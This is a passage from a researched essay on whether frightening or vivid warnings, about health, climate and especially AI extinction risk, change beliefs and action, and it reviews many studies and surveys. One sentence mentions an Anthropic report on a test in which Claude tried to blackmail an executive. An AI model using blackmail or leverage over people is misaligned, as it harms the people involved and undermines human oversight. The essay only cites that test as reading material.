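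The argument later became more heated. Peters, Ruiter and Kok, with two other psychologists, concluded in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) that the evidence doesn't support any positive effect of fear appeals. White and Albarracín replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018) that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Dolores Albarracín also co-wrote both larger meta-analyses, which means much of this dispute is between two teams. Health organisations also disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

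The teams disagree partly because they count different things as success. Six experiments are very few, but they measured what people did, and people can easily tell a researcher they will floss without doing it. Newer studies have mostly measured attitudes and intentions instead. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024, and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart didn't change how many people got a tetanus injection.

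People may also know a remedy that a message doesn't mention. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet already knows that quitting would help. The effect of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement therefore comes largely from people who already knew a remedy. Bigsby and Albarracín did find 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on its own remedy, and those fear appeals still had a positive effect, of 0.23. But the doubts could be mild. For example, one message said only that people can become infected with HIV even while using a condom.

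They also found that telling people they were capable of the action made no measurable difference. The average effect was 0.29 with such encouragement and 0.31 without it. This finding is provisional, because only one of their studies varied this encouragement separately from claims that the action would work. If it holds, frightened people mainly need to hear that the action would work.

### More fear

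The dispute over graphic language is more about how much to frighten people than whether to. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had compared at least three levels of fear. On average, the most frightening messages did about as well as the moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05). But results varied widely between studies, with some large gains and some large losses, and the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24. A campaigner therefore can't safely conclude that describing the dying adds nothing once people have heard that everyone could die.

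Messages that stressed both how bad a threat was and how exposed the audience was to it had an effect of 0.39, against 0.12 for messages that stressed neither. Fear appeals worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits such as exercise (0.43 against 0.21). They also worked slightly better on audiences with more women. Mentioning death made no consistent difference, although some psychologists expect people to avoid thoughts of their own mortality. The studies differed in many ways at once, so these comparisons don't prove what caused the differences in effect.

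The same data give little support to the idea that pictures scare people into complying. Text-only messages had an average effect of 0.36, and messages with pictures or videos had an average effect of 0.20, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### The elusive vividness effect

In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on whether vivid messages persuade better than dull ones. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes their conclusion that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Many studies had found that concrete language or photographs made no difference.

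Taylor and Thompson suggested that the effect of vividness might not show up in the laboratory, where volunteers read whatever the researcher hands them. Outside the laboratory, a vivid message may be more persuasive simply because people notice it. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly tested this in 1993 by letting some participants pay attention to whatever they liked. To their surprise, the vivid message persuaded those participants less than the dull one.

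In experiments from 1988, Taylor, Thompson and two colleagues found a reason why people still believe that vividness persuades. Participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages didn't change their attitudes any more than dull ones did. If that is common, campaigners who choose a gruesome image and critics who worry about its influence may both be overestimating its effect.

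Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis is more favourable to vividness. It combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions. These averages look similar to those for fear but are less robust. Without the most extreme studies, they drop to 0.17 and 0.22. Blondé and Girandola also had to leave out studies that reported no effect without giving figures, which pushes the averages up. They tested for a bias towards publishing positive results and judged it unlikely, though both tests came close to the usual threshold for detecting one.

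Nearly all the experiments concerned health or products for sale, and vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was pleasant. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, an older article in a marketing journal, gives a plausible reason. It argues that vividness can help, hurt or do nothing, depending on how favourable the information it brings to mind is. A vivid story about a machine killing everyone could remind one reader of last summer's hacking incidents and another of a bad film.

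Stories about individuals seem to be the most promising form of vividness. In Blondé and Girandola's data, personal testimony changed intentions more than other kinds did, while replacing abstract words or pictures with concrete ones had less effect. But only five experiments on intentions used testimony.

### Snails and foaming martyrs

Vivid detail can also pull attention away from the argument. In *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (2000), Smith and Shaffer expected the effect to depend on whether the image fits the point. They gave 45 students one of three versions of a text about smoking, drinking and overeating. The plain version said that alcohol slows people's reactions and so makes accidents more likely. The second warned of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". The third said that alcohol slows reactions "to a snail's pace", an image that has little to do with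 the danger of drinking. Students rated the second and third versions as equally vivid, but those who read the second later remembered 6.5 of the arguments on average, against 4.2 for each of the others.

A second experiment, with 288 students, tested whether vivid images affect how well people judge an argument. The students read a case for not telling the public about every terrorist threat to airlines. Some read strong arguments and others read weak ones, such as that panicking passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. One vivid version attributed the threats to "a zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls, which fits the argument because it makes the threats look harmless. The other attributed them to "foaming martyrs", which works against the argument because most people would want to know if such a person had threatened their flight.

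Students then rated the proposal on a nine-point scale. Those who had read the plain text rated it 2.1 points higher after the strong arguments than after the weak ones. With the fitting images the gap grew to 2.6 points, and with the martyrs it shrank to 1.2. So the ill-fitting image made students worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. The fitting images helped the strong arguments but hardly improved the weak ones, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that graphic language makes bad reasoning more persuasive.

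This happened mainly among students who don't enjoy thinking hard, while those who do judged the arguments on their merits whatever the images. We also don't know how general the result is. When Blondé and Girandola compared 31 experiments, fit didn't explain why vividness worked in some and not others. Still, the advice is easy to follow. A picture of the Terminator beside an article about AI systems improving their own code is probably a mistake, because it makes readers think of metal skeletons instead of software.

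### A 1% chance of an electric shock

Fear can make people care less about how likely a danger is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee showed this in 2001 by asking people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful but harmless electric shock.

| Prospect | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
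| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The second chance is 99 times as high as the first. People offered 18 times as much to avoid the higher chance of losing the money, but less than 50 percent more to avoid the higher chance of the shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people attend less to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this tendency probability neglect in 2002. In a small study, he asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water. Some read an emotional description of a gruesome and painful death from cancer, and others read only that the cancer was fatal. The gruesome description raised their offers, and a tenfold difference in the risk produced a much less than tenfold difference in the offers.

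In 2010, Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov questioned the role of emotion. They found that people also pay little attention to probability when they price ordinary objects that arouse no strong feelings. An alternative explanation is that money is already a number, so anyone can multiply $20 by 1%, but people don't know how to do the same with an electric shock. Human extinction is like the shock under either explanation, because it is both terrifying and hard to price.

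These findings count against the idea that a speaker can be as graphic as they like if they also state the odds. Readers of the flood scene may understand that the dam holds nine times in ten and still react as they would if it held 999 times in a thousand. Unlike the conjunction experiments, which show people believing a wrong probability, these studies suggest that people can know the right one and make little use of it. If so, Clark's "non-zero chance" could alarm an audience almost as much as Hubinger's 10%, even though the two probabilities may differ by a factor of a thousand.

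### Eight billion deaths

A sober statistic, by contrast, can fail because it stirs too little feeling. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that people's feelings don't keep up with the number of victims, and that large tolls leave them numb. In a 1997 study, he, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. That is about $1,100 per life in the first case and $100 in the second.

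The 9,000 lives are 60% of the 15,000 people at risk, and 60% of 290,000 would be 174,000. Respondents' actual answer lies between 9,000 and 174,000, as if they cared about both the number of lives and the share.

Vivid description could correct this numbness, because people who feel nothing about a number often feel something about a person. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic let people who had just earned $5 donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average to $1.43. The finding became famous, but when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with about a thousand people, they found no such difference. One victim may still move people more than many victims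 do, but the effect is probably much smaller than Small and her colleagues found.

Even an effective story doesn't show readers how large a disaster is. The death of one family is just as sad in an account of a burst dam as in an account of human extinction. A vivid passage may make deaths feel real, but readers still need the number to know that extinction would kill eight billion people.

Extinction also involves more than the number of people who die. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a future without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, and one in which it kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought that the step from 80% to everyone was a bigger loss than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. That rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences. Judging the step to 80%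 to be worse isn't obviously a mistake, since it kills 6.4 billion people and the step from there to everyone kills 1.6 billion. Extinction is the bigger loss only if the people who would never be born count for a great deal, and a graphic scene of mass death doesn't show them.

### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change is the closest thing to AI catastrophe that researchers have tested extensively. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published two experiments suggesting that dire messages can make people doubt the science. In the first, 97 students read an article about global warming that began with the same facts but ended with either a warning of terrible consequences or possible solutions. The students had earlier answered questions about how strongly they believed that the world is just and that people get what they deserve. Those who believed strongly in a just world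 became more sceptical about global warming after the dire ending, while the hopeful ending made students less sceptical.

The second experiment had only 45 participants. They unscrambled sentences that implied either that the world is just or that it isn't, then watched frightening videos about the climate, including one with a train rushing towards a little girl. Those whose sentences implied a just world were afterwards more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Feinberg and Willer argue that people who believe the innocent are safe find it hard to accept that climate change harms innocent people, and that doubting the warming is easier for them than giving up that belief.

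Both samples are small, and psychologists have had trouble replicating other studies that used scrambled sentences to shift people's beliefs. In the first experiment, only the hopeful ending offered solutions, so Witte's theory would predict the same result even if beliefs about justice played no part. The experiments give some reason to think that frightening people about the climate can backfire, but they don't establish that it usually does.

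In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and many colleagues published a far larger study, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. It tested a similar message but was not a replication. They compared eleven ways of encouraging people to act on climate change with a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One was a gloomy account of what climate change will do, designed to arouse negative emotions. It raised people's willingness to share information about climate change on social media by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten.

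The researchers also let participants do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for those that fitted a rule, and paid for a tree for each page completed. None of the messages made participants do more of this work, and the gloomy one, which had spread best, made them do less. This matters for judging warnings about AI because the easiest evidence to find, such as Coxon's 150 million views, measures how widely a message spread rather than how much effort people made in response.

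The tree task is an odd measure because someone who cares deeply about the climate might reasonably prefer to spend the time on something else. The gains in beliefs and support for climate policies were also small. The best message for beliefs improved them by 2.3%, and a different message improved policy support by 2.6%. A few paragraphs, whether frightening or hopeful, probably won't transform public opinion.

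### No pill for superintelligence

Most of the fear-appeal evidence concerns dangers to the reader's own health. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, 202 of the 248 samples were about health, and most of the participants were university students. The recommended action was usually something an individual could do, such as using a condom or seeing a doctor, and there was good evidence that the action worked.

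Fear may be less effective for problems that nobody can solve alone. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06, from eleven comparisons, for messages about the environment. The earlier meta-analysis, which also counted attitudes, found an effect of 0.24 for environmental and social topics, close to its overall average, so the gap may be smaller than Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest.

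For most people, AI catastrophe has the features that, according to Witte's theory, lead to denial. The threat is extreme, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet is a very clear statement of low efficacy. The larger meta-analyses found no sign of backfiring, so the theory may be wrong about denial, but those studies included almost nothing like this case. Senators and heads of AI companies can do more about the threat than ordinary readers can, since a senator can propose a law and an executive can stop a training run.

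People who warn the public sometimes suggest a single, easy action, such as signing a petition or writing to a politician, and one-off requests did better in the health studies. But the promise that mattered in those studies was that the action works. Most readers know that they can write a letter, but they have much less reason to think that it would make extinction less likely. Someone writing a leaflet about condoms has good evidence that they work, while a campaigner has little evidence that a letter will help to prevent extinction.

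## What happens to people's beliefs when they meet alarming claims about AI?

A few studies have tested warnings about AI itself. In most of them, participants see something alarming and then say how dangerous they think AI is. The largest study tested the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of human extinction from AI draws attention away from immediate harms.

### Five headlines

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered all three, meaning they recorded in advance what they would test. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

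In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a consistent New York Times style, so even the extinction headlines were probably fairly sober.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For each outcome, they judged whether AI could cause it, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. In the table, β is the average number of points by which the extinction headlines changed a rating. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the number of tests. Researchers usually want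 it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study and scale | β | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
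| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also above zero, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. However, only one of the six is clearly distinguishable from chance.

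The exception is the 0.42-point drop in the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a slight rise. Even if the drop was real, it might not mean that people cared less. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may rate job losses a 7 instead of an 8 because they now reserve the top of the scale for something worse.

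Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. This is a slightly weaker claim than their title makes, but it seriously challenges the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry.

The clearest effect, a rise in capability ratings, doesn't show that readers raised their p(doom). Readers rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and after the first study Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording might mix up likelihood and impact. Someone can believe, for example, that the world's nuclear weapons are capable of killing billions of people while thinking nuclear war very unlikely this year.

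Participants in Study 3 also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, and even of benefits. If they had taken the statements literally, they should have rated the death of everyone far higher than biased software. Perhaps they used the top of the scale for anything very important, or perhaps the word "extinction" had little meaning for them, as some people think is true of the public.

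### Front pages and committee rooms

Some critics, including the editors of Nature in a 2023 editorial that Hoes and Gilardi cite, say that talk of extinction crowds out other subjects. They are worried about more than readers' opinions. A survey respondent can rate both extinction and biased hiring software 9 out of 10, but editors and legislators have to choose what to leave out. Ratings also don't measure salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the first two studies, but their conclusion depends on the ratings.

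The control group read no headlines, whereas a person who reads about extinction outside the experiments may be doing so instead of reading about deepfakes. Suppose an editor replaces half of a newspaper's stories on immediate harms with stories on extinction. Judging by the experiments, the new stories would leave readers as worried about bias as they were before. But readers would also miss stories that would have made them more worried, so they would end up less concerned about bias than if the editor had kept the original stories.

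Extinction warnings could also increase attention to other AI problems. A newspaper that hires an AI reporter because of the extinction stories may publish more about bias too. To test this, researchers would have to count articles, grants or bills on each subject before and after a burst of warnings, and estimate what the numbers would have been without it. That is difficult because an event like the attack on Hugging Face produces warnings and ordinary news at the same time.

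### From one sentence to eight pages

People seem to respond more to an article than to a sentence. In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues gave some Americans a one-sentence message saying that some people think AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who got the message, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

Researchers at Georgia State University used longer texts in May 2024. Their sample of about 3,000 people matched the American population on age, education and several other traits. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education, and others read an equally long article on the harm AI could do in the same areas. The second article was about errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write, not extinction.

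On a seven-point scale, readers of the negative article expected AI's effects to be 0.80 points worse than people who had read only the definition. The positive article had half the effect, improving expectations by 0.40 points. Support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points after the negative article and rose by 0.24 after the positive one. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive one didn't reduce it.

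The bad news also made readers slightly less inclined to say that science can overcome almost any problem, and more inclined to say that it creates new ones (a shift of 0.22 points). This may be a reasonable inference, since AI is a product of science, but few people who warn about AI are trying to make that point.

The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so no one in it could be dropped this way. People in the article groups may therefore be more patient on average than those in the control group, which makes these numbers a little less reliable.

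Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment from January to May 2026, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly to find out whether describing AI in human terms misleads people. They also wanted to check that people's views could change at all in a single session, so they gave 100 Americans seven or eight pages of readings that they called "Doomsday". These were excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, the New York Times article on Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on a test in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive. Ninety-seven people passed a comprehension test on the readings.

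Their average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, a tenth of the distance between the most positive and most negative answers. Their confidence that testing can make AI safe also fell, from 2.17 to 1.85. Answers about whether humans might lose control of AI fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, but Hou and colleagues judged that result inconclusive. It is odd that people were no more worried about losing control after reading eight pages about catastrophe.

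The Doomsday group's agreement fell by 0.14 points, probably because the questions changed. Before reading, people said whether they agreed with mild statements, such as that humans may become too reliant on AI. Afterwards they got stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell more, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points, among people who had read neutral articles. Compared with them, the Doomsday readers ended up more worried about losing control. The same comparison makes the result on safety testing stronger, because the neutral groups became more confident in testing.

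In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues compared versions of the same neutral articles that differed only in wording. They wrote in one version that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Across 718 readers, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The researchers suggest that readers respond more to what a text claims than to its style. That would weaken the case for softening graphic warnings to calm readers. But the experiment tested only the immediate effect of one feature of style.

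### Fear, hope and famous names

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment on tone that Johanna ran for a master's degree at Oxford. She assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All the articles said that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it got out of control. One dealt only with the risks, one emphasised promising work on reducing them, and one began with fear and ended with hope.

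The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers also found this article less credible than the others, which limited its effect. These findings give some support to both defenders and critics of stark language.

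All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. Johanna asks readers to be cautious because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter added that with only one article for each tone, some other feature of an article could have caused the difference. The hopeful article also described safety work that the frightening one left out, so the articles differed in facts as well as tone.

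The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about existential risks, did some of the earliest work on this question. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis (2023) surveyed 500 people, each of whom saw one of ten news articles or videos. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

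Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a second round in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven more items. The largest rise, of 11 percentage points, followed an article in Time in which Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. Another Time article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, produced a rise of about 4 points. This gap is weak evidence that Yudkowsky's bluntness made the difference, because only 50 people read each article and both groups' concern rose by the same 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory thought trust mattered more, because articles from outlets such as The Economist and CNN generally did better than those from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted.

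Neither round had a control group, so some people may have raised their estimates just because they could tell what the survey was about. The Observatory also counted any rise in a person's estimate as an increase in awareness, whether it was from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 99%. This makes sense if the public's estimates start far too low, but it can't show whether a warning pushed them too high.

One commenter on the first round didn't want to measure success by how many people "now have a new nightmare to stress them out". Someone replied that people have a right to know, and that nobody wishes they had heard about climate change later. Both comments are about whether people should hear the warning, not whether they understood it correctly.

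### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the book's case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

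*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the event's audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate afterwards was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

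Those figures suggest more persuasion than took place, because most of the audience had arrived worried. The median beforehand was already 50%, and 93% agreed about the priority, although the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. The jump from 50% to 70% also exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

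People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title aren't typical of the public. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, although respondents weren't told to assume unimpeded development. In a 2024 survey of Harvard's own undergraduates, about 40% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. So the 70% doesn't show what the public would believe after hearing Soares.

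The study also had no control group, such as people who heard a different speaker and answered the same questions twice. Without one, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room full of worried people, or from a wish to please the speaker. The survey was anonymous, which helps a little. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they weren't convinced, the results would overstate the talk's effect. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, but he and Kestin mention most of these problems themselves.

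The most interesting results compare people who knew different amounts beforehand.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers and experts began with similar estimates, but by the end the newcomers' tended to be higher. If the newcomers were learning what the experts already knew, the two groups' estimates should have ended up close together. Another possible explanation is that people are easily carried away when they hear a strong argument for the first time. There were only ten experts, two of whom changed their minds, so we can't conclude much from their results.

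People also became more confident in their estimates after the hour-long event. Newcomers' confidence rose the most, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But it is also a reason to worry, because Hinton, who has thought about the question for years, says that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

### The same facts in more detail

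None of these studies isolates the effect of graphic detail, which is the main issue in the dispute over lurid language. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, the Georgia State researchers varied whether the news was good or bad, and Johanna varied the tone. In each case people read different claims, so they had a reason to reach different conclusions. A direct test would give two groups the same claims and the same probability, but describe the deaths to only one group. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have done this for AI.

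The closest recent research is on subjects other than AI. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks people about their lives and helps them write a story in which a distant risk has affected them. In one experiment with 1,007 people, some used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to research training. In another with 894 people, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. Other participants read a story by an expert or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

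Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. People's views on government policy changed less predictably. They shifted by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, where the difference from people who wrote about an unrelated subject could have been chance. So a risk can come to feel much closer to someone without greatly changing which policies they support.

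This still doesn't isolate the effect of detail. In the science experiment, the expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, so it contained different facts and a happier ending. People who used the system also wrote part of their story themselves, which takes more thought than reading. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured closeness and attitudes, so the results don't show whether people judged the likelihood of a satellite attack more accurately afterward.

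Concrete descriptions may make AI's dangers look smaller. In a survey reported in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), students rated risks such as job loss and mass surveillance at 3.70 on average when the questions named them directly, but at 2.98 when the same risks appeared in a concrete scenario. The lower rating may be reasonable, because a scenario covers only one way something can go wrong. The survey also didn't hold the facts constant between the two kinds of question.

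The other gap in this research is whether readers understand a warning accurately. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines which warnings mobilise people, and most of the work above, like the older research on fear, measures how far a warning moves them. To test understanding, researchers could show readers Hubinger's posts, then ask what probability he gave, over how many years, and whether he was talking about today's chatbots. Half of the copies could include a graphic account of how people would die, with everything else unchanged. Hou and colleagues' method of editing only the wording would suit this well. The critics would have good evidence if readers of the graphic version more often remembered 10% as 50%, or thought he meant this year's models, while the defenders would have good evidence if those readers remembered the claim better.

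Most of the studies question people within minutes of the warning. Georgiadis didn't follow up with her participants, but cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last. The only long series comes from asking new groups of Americans the same open question, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share who named AI, robots or something similar was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in the latest survey, which covered 300 people and followed the hacking incidents of summer 2026.

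The Observatory warns against taking the 34% too literally, because some participants didn't answer seriously. The rise is still large enough to be real. But Americans spent those years using ChatGPT and reading about AI agents breaking into other companies, as well as hearing warnings, so the series can't show how much of the change came from what Hinton, Soares or Coxon said.

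## Which warnings make people want to act?

It is easy to tell a pollster that AI might wipe out humanity, but campaigners want people to rank AI above other problems and then act, for example by signing a petition or changing their vote. Many people who believe a warning do neither. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 22% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in everyday life. When asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Wilson cites these figures in *Effective AI Outreach* and argues that at least 22% of people should be worrying a lot. But someone can accept that a disaster may well happen by the 2070s and still worry more about immediate problems such as paying rent.

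### Eighteen messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which warnings about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by contacting a local representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. A typical respondent saw each message three or four times.

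This technique, maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, stops people from rating everything as very important. A simple way to score it is to subtract the number of "least" picks from the number of "most" picks. Suppose that 100 people see the same four messages and choose as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 5 | +40 |
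| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 5 | 60 | −55 |

The MaxDiff scores always add up to zero, so one message comes first and another comes last whether all four would get people to sign a petition or none would. This means MaxDiff can show which message people prefer, but not whether any of them would get people to act.

In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest and the three about children also did well, with little difference among them. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. The abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

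Each theme's average depends on only three one-sentence messages, so one weak message can lower it a lot. Mental health did poorly largely because of this message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero. Messages about jobs and children did better when they stressed a risk. Trippenbach and colleagues take this as further evidence that tangible messages persuade better than appeals to consensus or "emotionally vivid but detached storytelling". But they had only six messages on those two themes, and messages this short are a poor test of graphic description.

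They also conclude that a message's theme matters more than its presentation. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* gives some reason to doubt this. Inequality was a weak theme in the MaxDiff test, but when the institute asked American voters which statements about AI they agreed with, one of the two most popular was that AI is working against "the working man" to install "a rich and powerful elite". Angrier wording might have made the inequality messages more effective, or people may agree with a complaint about the rich without finding it a good reason to write to anyone.

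Warnings about jobs may have a similar problem. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A warning about jobs could therefore rank as the most motivating and still mainly lead people to retrain.

Wilson tested warnings about catastrophic AI risk without ranking them against other subjects. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts, and they spent an average of three minutes on the survey. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These percentages are probably too high. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, there was no control group, and people had to judge for themselves whether the text had changed their minds. The survey also offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one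 of "less concerned". Still, the pilot illustrates how a subject could come last in a ranking and yet raise concern among people who read about it on its own. A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average, though the differences between the texts could be due to chance.

Neither study recorded whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician.

### Why did extinction come last?

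Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations:

- People avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world, so they may dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".
- People underestimate exponential growth. A scenario in which AI keeps speeding up its own development therefore feels unrealistic to them.
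- People engage more with information that they can relate to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, because the messages differed by theme and didn't vary death, growth or personal relevance separately. Trippenbach and his co-authors acknowledge that they are inferring that theories from other fields apply to AI. Some of their results also fit the explanations badly.

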